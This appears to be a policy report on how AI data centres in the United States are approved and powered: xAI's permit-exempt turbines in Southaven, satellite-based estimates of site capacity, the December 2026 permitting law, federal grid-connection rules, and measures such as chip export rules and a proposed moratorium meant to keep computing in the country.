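SpaceXAI agreed in July 2026 to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The news came a day before the first three would have reached the one-year limit in the state's exemption. By the end of August, the company said it had shut down 11 (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*).

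### What residents and officials knew

Local development officials negotiated over Colossus 1 under non-disclosure agreements. The agreements kept xAI's identity and plans from the public and most of the city council until the chamber of commerce announced the project on 5 June 2024. By then work had been under way for six weeks, and the first computers started about ten weeks after the announcement. Residents had almost no time to object before the data centre was running.

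In Mississippi, xAI wrote to the state regulator about its turbines on 25 July 2025. Four days later, the regulator sent a letter exempting them from a permit, and the first three were on site by 1 August. An ordinary permit application for a major source would have been open to public comment. Because of the exemption, residents had no application to read or hearing to attend.

Regulators learned of the plan in stages. xAI's consultants described 16 turbines in August 2025, 18 in September and 27 in December. Investors could already read about a much larger plan. Solaris, a listed company that supplies the turbines, expected to have more than 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, according to SemiAnalysis. Part of that capacity may have been for the plant that later received a permit, so the consultants' emails were not necessarily misleading.

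The secrecy has continued. Before Musk announced the Spam site, Harress asked SpaceXAI, eight Southaven officials and the state regulator to confirm the plans, and none did. Gaffney found black fabric covering the fence around the power plant.

The tenants of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are easier to identify than those of many data centres in Virginia or Johor, even though neighbours struggled to find out how many turbines were running. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would take all of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as users of Colossus 2. SpaceX also had to publish chip numbers and power figures before it sold shares to the public.

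### Reconstructing a site from outside

Epoch AI starts with company announcements, news reports and social media posts, then looks for the site in satellite images. Rows of fans, backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Images from different dates show when land clearing began and when roofs and cooling equipment appeared. The researchers sometimes also use thermal images from drones to check whether equipment is running.

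The researchers make a first estimate of the IT power, the electricity used by the computers, from the cooling equipment, because nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. They use each cooling unit's size and number of fans to estimate how much heat it can remove, multiply by the number of units, and divide by a factor that allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

A second method, based on the number of chips, is more reliable when that number is known. SpaceX disclosed that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts of computing power. Epoch AI multiplies the power of AI servers by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, which gives the 239 megawatts in the table. An image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, so the two methods roughly agree.

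Outsiders can also use these estimates to check a company's claims. When Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, Epoch AI's satellite analysis found only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Estimates of IT power are usually less exact than the 2025 comparison suggests. Epoch AI expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so if the estimate is 350 megawatts, the true value is probably between 250 and 490, still far below a gigawatt.

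Besides listing the generators, a permit application may include details a picture can't show, such as blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name, often before construction begins. Without these files, researchers have to wait until something is visible, and even then they can miss a great deal. Amazon's standard data centres, for example, have no obvious cooling fans outside. The public database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

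The exemption in Southaven created a similar gap inside the United States. Without permit applications for the temporary turbines, critics had to rely on pictures taken from aircraft and drones, and on emails between the regulator and xAI's consultants. They could still obtain those emails and challenge the regulator's decision in court, whereas outsiders in a country where the government releases no such correspondence would have had only the pictures.

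### Time saved and the cost of the disputes

SpaceX told investors that it brought the first cluster at Colossus 1 online in 122 days and the first at Colossus 2 in 91, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. It compared these times with about two years for a new 100-megawatt data centre. The first 139 megawatts at Colossus 1 took 131 days by Epoch AI's dates, which is close to SpaceX's figure. Epoch AI puts the first cluster at Colossus 2 almost eight months after land clearing, so SpaceX must have started counting later.

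Measured from the start of work, xAI therefore saved about 20 months at the first site and 16 at the second. Compared with DayOne's year and a half in Johor, it saved about 14 and 10 months. The advantage is smaller for a whole campus. Epoch AI finds that the large sites it tracks take 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, and Colossus 2 came close to a gigawatt after nearly 16 months.

Only part of this came from running turbines without permits. Colossus 2's first cluster was operating by mid-October 2025, and the state issued its permit for the other 41 turbines some time before the appeal in April 2026. If the permit came shortly before the appeal, waiting for it would have delayed xAI by almost six months, plus the time to install the turbines. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, 239 megawatts would bring in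 $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion in six months.

The plaintiffs want penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation that lasted from August 2025 to the end of July 2027 could cost at most about $91 million. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes a $1.25 billion-a-month contract with Anthropic, from which SpaceX would earn that amount in just over two days. If the court treated each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation for the whole period, the maximum would be nearly $2.5 billion and could cancel out the gain. Judges often impose much less than the maximum, so xAI would probably still gain more than it paid in penalties unless the court ordered it to switch the turbines off.

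The company also spent $7 million on a sound wall, which does little to quieten the plant, and it faces a proposed class action over the noise. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to reject several of the claims. These figures don't include the harm to nearby residents. One woman told Gaffney that the turbines kept her children awake and that she didn't think the family could afford to move.

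### Data centres in orbit

In early 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to one million satellites as an orbital data centre system. In its application, SpaceX emphasised near-constant solar power and low operating costs, according to The Next Web. Gizmodo reports that it also promised less environmental harm than from data centres on the ground. The argument that orbit avoids zoning and community opposition comes from Robot Today, a trade publication, and has not been SpaceX's main case for the idea. SpaceX would still need government approval for the satellites, and it warned investors that the idea may never be commercially viable.

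## The federal fast track in the United States, from executive orders to the December 2026 law

xAI saved time in Memphis because state and county officials let it. Since January 2025 the federal government has tried to speed up AI campuses with its own powers: it owns a lot of land, carries out reviews under NEPA and regulates the interstate grid. Most of the approvals a campus needs are outside those powers. The federal fast track can therefore save a few projects more than a year, while most will hardly notice it.

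### Two presidents' orders

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites on federal land that companies could lease for AI data centres. The order covered "frontier" data centres, meaning those that could be used to develop a model close to or better than the best at the time, and set no threshold in megawatts. Construction was supposed to start by the beginning of 2026, and the sites to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

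The leases required developers to pay the full cost, bring enough new clean power to match their consumption, and help assess the national-security implications of the AI models they trained there. None of the planning, air or grid approvals in Singapore, Ireland or Memphis gave a government information about the security implications of AI models.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318. The new order favours data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines and equipment that serve them. A project can qualify through its electrical load, a commitment of at least $500 million, or selection by a cabinet secretary. Even at the lowest building cost in Qu and colleagues' model, a 100-megawatt data centre costs $960 million excluding chips, so nearly any project that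 meets the load threshold will also meet the $500 million threshold.

The order is meant to keep these projects out of full NEPA review. It asks agencies to apply or create categorical exclusions, which are lists of actions that normally have too little effect on the environment to need a study. It also presumes that federal loans or grants covering less than half of a project's cost don't make the project federal, so the money alone would not trigger a review. Projects that still need federal permits can go on a public dashboard, where agencies post a shared timetable. *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds that the order told the Environmental Protection Agency to change its air, water and waste rules to speed up permits on federal and private land.

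An executive order can only tell agencies how to use the discretion they already have, and the next president can revoke it. The administration went further in January 2026, when the White House Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its NEPA regulations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *White House completes plan to curb bedrock environmental law* (2026). Each agency now follows its own procedures. But statutes set the deadlines for lawsuits and the powers of the courts, so only Congress could change them.

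### Campuses on federal land

The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and chose four of them that July: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four are nuclear research or former weapons sites with plenty of land, existing security and, usually, strong power lines. In October 2025 the Air Force also offered land at five of its bases.

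Progress was slow at first. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), published that December, describes the four Energy Department sites only as places where the department planned to invite private partners. Its sample of 19 energy projects that developers had announced for data centres includes none at those sites. Even a developer who signed a lease at the start of 2026 would normally have needed one to two years to build, so federal land can have added little or no operating AI capacity by the end of that year. Biden's target of full operation by the end of 2027 now looks very hard to meet.

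Federal land has so far been more useful for power. Fervo Energy is building a geothermal plant in Utah to supply Google, with 500 megawatts planned and room to grow to 2 gigawatts. Fervo needed the Bureau of Land Management's approval to drill on federal land. Google and Fervo announced the project in June 2024, before either executive order.

### The law of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026 and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later. It covers far more than data centres, including pipelines, mines, dams and transmission lines. In its explainer *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the law, called the bill the most ambitious attempt to streamline infrastructure permits in modern American history.

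The biggest changes to NEPA affect what happens after an agency has approved a project. The table draws on Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) for the law as signed, and on Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, for the earlier rules.

| | Earlier rule | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a review | six years | 150 days |
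| Who can sue | anyone the decision harms | only those who commented during the review |
| What a court can do about a faulty review | cancel the approval | send the review back for correction |
| Length of nationwide permits under the Clean Water Act | five years | ten years |

A developer can therefore keep building while the agency repairs a faulty study. Bookbinder thinks this makes the study meaningless, because a bad one doesn't put the project at risk. But he concedes that the rule changes less than it appears to. Courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a poor review, since the agency usually reaches the same decision again, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to defer to agencies on what a review should cover. He also says 150 days is more than enough for anyone who followed the process. The limit is harder on people who learn of a project late.

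#### Deadlines and exclusions

BAAJA tightens the deadlines that Congress set for NEPA studies in 2023, according to *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News. The October version that Bookbinder analysed would have let applicants go to court to enforce the deadlines. Senior career officials responsible for a late review would have had to spend at least half of each week fixing it. The head of the agency, unless that was the defence secretary, could not have travelled more than 25 miles on official business until the review was finished.

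Deadlines work best when an agency has enough staff to meet them, as the reform of American drug reviews suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must also authorise and then provide enough money to restore the agencies' capacity. If the permitting agencies get deadlines without staff, they will probably write less thorough studies or use more exclusions.

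The law also excludes projects with limited federal involvement from NEPA review. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill as introduced, describes other ways to avoid a new study. An agency could combine several categorical exclusions for one project, or rely on a state, tribal or other federal review that served the same purpose. Bookbinder objects that the bill set no standard for how good a state's review had to be. The bill gave agencies 180 days to rewrite their procedures. The signed law gives them until 1 June 2027, 180 days after the signing, so the exclusions may not have their full effect until then.

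#### Protection for issued permits

BAAJA makes it harder for the federal government to withdraw permits it has issued. *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* (Geman, 2026) describes this as a priority for renewable energy groups and for Democrats angry at the administration's treatment of wind and solar projects. The protection would also cover a federally permitted gas plant built for a data centre.

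Bookbinder reads the October text much more broadly. He argues that it permanently froze the terms of all of a project's federal permits and made federal environmental law nearly impossible to enforce against the project. If he is right and the final wording is similar, a developer who needs no federal permit might want a minor one for the protection.

Seventeen state attorneys general wrote a letter raising concerns about the same provisions. C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that supported the bill, acknowledged that the letter "raises hard questions" and commissioned a legal analysis from Arnold & Porter in response. Courts will have to settle how far the protection goes.

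#### Transmission lines and charges to data centres

States decide the route of most power lines. Before BAAJA, federal regulators could approve a line that a state had blocked only if it ran through an area the Energy Department had designated, and at the end of 2025 the department had not finished designating any. The law expands federal authority to choose routes for certain large lines and to oversee how utilities plan them, according to Geman. This part of the law is the most likely to help data centres, though a line that starts the approval process in 2027 will probably not open until the 2030s.

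The law also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, cites a report by the consultancy Grid Strategies estimating that data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

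The extra $35 billion comes to $3.5 billion a year, or about 0.5 percent of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected the largest technology companies to spend on data centres in 2026. A charge of that size is very unlikely to push anyone abroad. It may even help developers at home if it addresses the complaint that households pay for data centres' substations. But in *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, the academics Cha and Kircher (2026) argue that the law would speed up data centre construction against voters' wishes with little or no effect on household bills.

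The permitting bill gives data centre developers faster federal permits and perhaps more transmission, and in return they pay more for their connections. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) therefore seems right to reject both the claim that the bill does nothing for data centres and the claim that it is an unqualified gift to them.

### How often a campus needs federal review

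A campus on private land needs NEPA review only for the parts that require a federal decision, and most parts do not.

| Part of the project | Who usually decides | NEPA review of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings on private land | city or county | no |
| Backup generators and gas turbines | state or local air agency | no |
| Gas pipeline within one state | state | usually no |
| Small wetland crossing or fill | Army Corps of Engineers, under a nationwide permit | no separate study |
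| Larger wetland fill | Army Corps of Engineers, under an individual permit | yes |
| Interstate gas pipeline | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | yes, for the pipeline |
| New nuclear plant | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | yes, for the plant |
| Campus on federal land | the agency that manages the land | yes, unless an exclusion applies |

Air permits are the most common link between data centres and federal environmental law, but they don't lead to NEPA reviews. States issue most of these permits, and a 1974 statute exempts Clean Air Act decisions from NEPA. The dispute over xAI's turbines in Southaven, for example, was about air permits, not a missing NEPA study.

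Virginia shows how little of the process is federal. In November 2025 the state had more than 660 data centres, the most in the country. Its environmental agency listed 184 air permits for new equipment at data centres, nearly all for backup diesel generators, and 21 pending applications. None of those permits would have required a NEPA study.

A nationwide permit is another way to avoid a separate study. The Army Corps of Engineers studies a category of work, such as utility lines that cross streams, once and then lets projects that meet the permit's conditions go ahead. The nationwide permit for commercial buildings covers the loss of up to half an acre of wetland. A developer with hundreds of acres can often arrange the buildings to stay under that limit.

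No federal agency seems to publish a count of the data centres that have gone through NEPA review. Given what triggers a review, probably only a small share of data centres on private land have had one. Reviews of the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that serve a campus are more common, and will become more so if developers turn to nuclear power or interstate gas.

The law doesn't give developers a way around local refusals either. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the text the law's sponsors proposed in early November, has sections on federal permits, power lines and federal land, but none on local zoning or state moratoria. New York's pause and the local bans therefore appear to stand. A developer could try to build on federal land instead, which is one reason Oregon's senators wanted to ban data centres there. ABC News' *Senate approves bill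 to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), another Associated Press report, says the Oregon senators' amendment never got a vote.

### The time a faster review could save

The median full federal study finished in 2024 took 2.2 years. Supporters of BAAJA often say that federal reviews take five years or more, which describes the slow cases better than the typical one. Under the 2023 limits, shorter assessments should take no more than a year.

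The time a developer saves depends on what else the project is waiting for. Suppose that a campus takes 18 months to build, that its state air permit takes 12 months and has to come first, and that the federal review runs alongside the air permit. The campus opens once both the building and its power are ready:

opening time = the later of (grid wait) and (the longer of air permit and federal review, plus 18 months).

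Using a five-year wait for the grid, as at the lower end of Qu and colleagues' range for Northern Virginia, removing the federal review would have these effects:

| Campus | Months to open with review | Without review | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private land, no federal permit, grid power | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Private land, 12-month wetland review, grid power | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Private land, 12-month wetland review, own power | 30 | 30 | 0 |
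| Federal land, 26-month review, grid power | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Federal land, 26-month review, own power | 44 | 30 | 14 |

Only a campus that needs a full review and brings its own power opens sooner. It opens 14 months sooner, which is worth about $1.1 billion at the $80 million a month used earlier for a gigawatt campus. These figures assume that no part of the project falls behind and that the law removes the review completely, so most real savings will be smaller. The table also leaves out lawsuits, which could add delay. In those cases, the new limits on courts would increase the saving.

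By contrast, if new transmission lines cut the grid wait from 60 months to 48, every campus in the table that uses the grid would open a year earlier. BAAJA's rules on power lines could therefore matter much more to data centres than its changes to NEPA, even though debate over the bill was mostly about environmental review.

Waiting for equipment can also delay a campus. In 2025 buyers of large transformers typically waited more than two years, and makers of large gas turbines were taking orders for delivery at the end of the decade. A developer who brings its own power supply to avoid the grid queue may still have to wait for turbines. A permitting law can shorten that wait only by making manufacturers confident enough to build more factories.

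Getting local consent usually takes less time than getting a grid connection, but it is less predictable. So far, moratoria seem likely to delay only a small part of planned capacity, but opposition is growing. In Heatmap News' October 2026 poll, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. A county can block a campus by refusing to rezone the land, however quickly the Army Corps of Engineers processes the wetland permit.

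### Federal rules for connecting large loads

Federal regulators had less control over grid connections for data centres than for power plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) requires the grid operator to study the effects of a new power plant before construction. The Congressional Research Service notes that no standard federal process existed for large new customers. The local utility or transmission company studied each connection under its own rules, so similar data centres could face quite different waits.

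In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider a proposal for new loads above 20 megawatts that connect directly to the transmission network. A data centre would pay for the upgrades it needed, and could get a quicker study if it agreed to reduce its demand when power was scarce or brought its own generation. That offer resembles Ireland's first approach, before EirGrid stopped connecting data centres around Dublin.

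FERC first addressed the narrower problem of data centres that some developers want to build beside power plants, using little power from the grid. Consumer advocates worry that these data centres would still rely on the network and leave others to pay for it, while developers reply that they shouldn't pay for lines they don't use. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, which runs the grid in a region from New Jersey to Illinois that includes Virginia, to create new types of transmission service that let these customers buy only as much grid service as they need, or accept interruptions.

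FERC's June 2026 order to the regional grid operators extended the work across much of the country, but whether connections get faster depends on which rules the operators change and whether utilities carry out the changes. The order doesn't cover most of Texas, one of the most popular states for new data centre campuses, because that area has a separate grid outside FERC's usual authority.

BAAJA requires regional grid operators to coordinate their planning as demand rises and makes data centres pay for their own connections, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). The November Senate text also has a section on speeding up the queue for generators to connect. That would help data centres indirectly by adding power to the grid, but it wouldn't move a campus up its utility's waiting list.

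### The supporters' case

The strongest argument for the law is that America needs more electricity. In a 2024 study, the Energy Department estimated that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 by 2028. The increase equals an average extra demand of 17 to 46 gigawatts. The Congressional Research Service warns that if supply falls short, developers could put new projects in other countries. The relocation argument is more plausible for power than for permits, because a gigawatt of extra supply is harder to find than another county to build in.

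Supporters also point to investment. Jarrod Agen, who runs the White House's energy council, said the law would release $1.5 trillion in energy projects held up by bureaucracy. He gave the figure while promoting the law, and permits are unlikely to be the only obstacle to those projects. Pacific Legal Foundation's *S.5653 Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) Coalition Letter* (2026), signed by free-market groups, argues that limits on lawsuits will give builders more certainty. C2ES Action supports the law because modelling it commissioned found that the bill would bring more clean energy, lower household electricity prices and reduce carbon emissions from power plants.

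House Speaker Mike Johnson presented the bill as a matter of national security because the United States is competing with China. The argument has some force for power lines and generators, which take years to build and are needed in large numbers by AI companies. It is weaker for data centres themselves, few of which need a NEPA review. The AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions, also supported the bill, as did fossil-fuel and renewable energy companies.

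### The objections

Tribes objected mainly to changes in historic preservation law. Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act requires federal agencies to consider a project's effects on historic places and to consult tribes that attach religious or cultural importance to them. The America the Beautiful for All Coalition (2026), a group of conservation and community organisations, wrote in early November that no tribe had been consulted on the changes and that the bill would make consultation optional. Senators then revised the text, but several tribal groups still opposed it, as Geman (2026) reported in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*.

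Neither the old rules nor the new ones require this consultation for a data centre on private land with no federal permit. The change matters more for transmission lines, pipelines and campuses on federal land, where a tribe may have sacred sites far from its current reservation.

Environmental groups fear that the law will bring more gas plants and pipelines, many of them for data centres. Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project called the bill a "backroom deal" and said senators were rushing it through without public hearings. Renewable projects also benefit from faster permits, so the effect on emissions depends on what companies build. Data centre developers who want power quickly have often chosen gas, so the groups have reason to worry, especially about the next few years.

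In the House, Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the natural resources committee, called the law the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, objected more narrowly that some of the NEPA changes "have gone way too far". Brittany Pettersen of Colorado said the bill would advance data centres on public lands. Her concern is the most specific to AI campuses, and the calculation above supports part of it, because skipping a review saves the most time on federal land.

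### What the public loses when an agency skips a review

A NEPA study informs the public of what an agency plans to approve, the alternatives it considered, and the effects it expects on water, air, wildlife and historic places. A full study also includes the public's comments and the agency's replies. The November Senate text keeps this purpose, stating that agencies must "consider and inform the public" about foreseeable effects, and adds that "Nothing in this Act mandates a particular outcome". But if a project falls under an exclusion, its neighbours may get no study and no chance to comment.

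For a campus on private land, the air permit would still list the generators, and the county would still hold a zoning hearing. Residents would mainly lose an account of the project as a whole, because separate permits describe its wetland, turbines and pipeline and may not explain how much water or power the finished campus would use. On federal land the loss is greater, because there may be no local zoning hearing to make up for the missing study.

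Shorter reviews also leave less time to respond. Bookbinder points out that a NEPA review gave environmental groups time to organise and inform the public. That time matters more under the new rule on lawsuits, because someone who didn't comment can't sue later. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*, written about a separate data centre bill, warns that developers often use non-disclosure agreements and shell companies to keep communities uninformed. A resident who learns of a project only after the comment period closes would lose the right to challenge its review, even if the 150 days had not begun.

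The law does provide some new information. According to Edwards, utilities will have to report separately the electricity they sell to data centres, and if a utility serves only one large campus, that figure would nearly reveal the campus's consumption. The November text also included a public tracker for environmental reviews and a section on collecting data about "computational load entities", which are large computing sites. It had no section on the AI models trained at these sites, so nothing has replaced the assessments Biden had wanted from companies on federal land.

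## Rules meant to keep computing at home

The December 2026 permitting law and the executive orders before it were meant to make American campuses easier to build. A government can also make it harder to build abroad, without changing its own approvals. Since January 2025, American politicians have put forward three such measures, none of which the government has enforced: a limit on the share of a company's AI chips held abroad, a ban on exporting AI hardware during a national moratorium, and a tax on companies that build data centres in other countries.

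### The chip rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the chip rule a week before President Biden left office. In the preamble to the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS cited national security and said it wanted advanced chips and AI models to spread only to users it could trust. Local opposition to data centres played no part in the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

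The full text, archived as BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), sorts foreign countries into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 favoured partners | Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway | no individual licence for companies based there or in the United States |
| Middle group | Malaysia, Mexico, Portugal, UAE | BIS would usually grant licences until the country used up its allowance |
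| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia | BIS would normally refuse |

Each middle-group country had an allowance for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It could raise this to as much as double by giving the US government assurances. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in this group, including Portugal but not Spain, so a company could buy chips freely for a site in Spain but not for one in Portugal.

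Large cloud companies could avoid the national allowances by becoming "universal validated end users". An approved company could send chips to its own data centres in most of the world, but had to keep within limits on where its total AI computing power sat. For an American company with 100,000 identical chips, the limits would have worked like this:

| Location | Limit | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign countries together | at most 50% | 50,000 |
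| All countries outside the United States and the 18 partners | at most 25% | 25,000 |
| Any one of those countries | at most 7% | 7,000 |

The other 50,000 chips would have to stay in the United States. To use the full 25,000, the company would need sites in at least four middle-group countries, because three would hold only 21,000.

The limits are shares of a company's total, so how much it can build abroad depends on how much it has at home. Suppose a company has 80,000 chips at home and 20,000 abroad when a moratorium stops it from adding any more in the United States. It could add another 60,000 abroad before having to stop, with 80,000 in each place. A company with most of its chips in America could therefore add many abroad, while one already near the limit could add almost none.

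The 50 percent limit also applied only to companies with the special status. As written, the rule allowed an American company building only in the 18 partner countries to use their general exemption and keep as many chips there as it liked. Canada and Norway, which take almost two-thirds of the relocated capacity in Qu and colleagues' slow-growth scenario, were both among the 18. The rule would therefore have done little to stop computing from moving to fairly open countries, but quite a lot to stop it from moving to the Gulf.

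The rule restricted training more than inference. Approved companies could run finished models for customers in most of the world, but they needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and the 18 partners. They also had to report the chips at each facility to BIS twice a year and accept inspections. Companies whose approval covered only one country had to list their customers as well. In November 2026, Malaysia was still considering a law to collect some of the same information.

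### Its withdrawal and the patchwork that followed

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Nvidia had argued that the rule would manipulate market outcomes and undermine American leadership, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule* reports that the department preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time.

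The Gulf agreements came within days and would have been hard to reconcile with the old limits. American companies were to receive about 400,000 chips a year in Abu Dhabi. Under the 7 percent limit, they would have needed a combined total of at least 5.7 million chips to place one year's supply there, and twice as many after a second year.

The department had not formally rescinded the rule when the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the matter. In May 2026 the office found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to pursue violations.

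Several narrower measures have taken its place. In January 2026 BIS set terms for selling certain less powerful AI chips to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the seller must certify that it ships less than half as much computing power to China and Macau as to customers in the United States, and that the sales won't delay American orders. Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew a draft of a new worldwide rule in March. Three days later the department invited American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The exemptions for the UAE followed in July.

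The November 2026 rule on remote access is the closest to a successor. It covers data centres that serve Chinese customers, restores the older licence requirements for several groups of countries, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that chips might be diverted. But Morrison Foerster notes that it exempts sales to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) therefore describes the rule as closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

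These measures control who gets American chips and who uses them. They don't limit how much of its own computing an American company can put abroad. A company refused a site in Virginia could still build in Johor, where it would get better treatment under the new rule than a local competitor would.

### The moratorium bill and its export ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026. The bill would go much further than New York's pause. Under the U.S. Senate text, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre once the bill became law, so work on half-finished campuses would also have to stop.

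The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, whatever the site's size. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. These criteria would include most large new data centres, even if their owners said they were for something other than AI.

The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass laws that ensure:

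- federal approval of AI products before companies release them
- policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and a share of the wealth for the public
- that later data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies
- union jobs at those data centres, and a right for the affected communities to refuse them

One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Meanwhile, the Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's water, energy, emissions, noise and land agreements, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Outsiders would learn far more about American data centres than they do from air permits, although the reports wouldn't have to name customers.

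A national moratorium on its own would give companies a much stronger reason to leave than any local refusal has, because they could not build in another county or state instead. If a tenth of the 38 gigawatts of capacity expected to open in the United States in 2027 moved abroad, that would be more than three times the capacity now operating in Johor.

To keep computing from moving abroad, the moratorium's sponsors would require the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. This could be very effective at first, since AI data centres abroad seem to rely almost entirely on American-designed processors. Computing could still move to a country that adopted similar laws, but it would be subject to similar protections there. The Office of Sen.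 Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to build dangerous AI.

The ban would not affect the use of chips already abroad, and nearly half of the world's computing capacity was outside the United States in 2024. Owners of American hardware in a country that didn't qualify could keep running it but couldn't transfer it to another AI data centre there. The ban would cover equipment but not rented access to it, so an American AI company could train its next model on chips that were already in Norway or Abu Dhabi.

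The problem of foreign chipmakers would develop more slowly. American law reaches many chips made outside the country, because BIS claims authority over products that depend on American technology or software. Its May 2025 guidance even treats the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a violation of American export controls, according to *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (Snyder, 2025). Washington can enforce such a claim against Nvidia or its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, but hardly against a data centre in China. If the ban lasted for years, the excluded countries would have good reason to buy from Huawei, even though its chips are less advanced.

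Deciding which countries qualify may be the hardest part. The bill sets no procedure for judging whether a country's laws are comparable, and the American laws it would compare them with don't exist yet. Probably no country would qualify on the first day, not even close allies. Sweden and Denmark might struggle even later, because their unions set wages mainly through collective agreements, while the bill's standard is "statutes or regulations". China already has binding rules on generative AI, and a lenient Commerce Secretary could give it credit for some of them.

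Chipmakers would push hard for leniency, because the freeze on American sites and the block on exports would leave them almost no lawful buyers for chips meant for new AI data centres. Congress has not passed the bill. If it does not do so before the current session ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The threatened tax

At a press conference on 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American companies building data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". He argued that otherwise "China will take all of them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said he hadn't yet told his officials about the tax. He also urged American communities to demand money from developers instead of blocking them, adding "We want them to build it here" (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech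 companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

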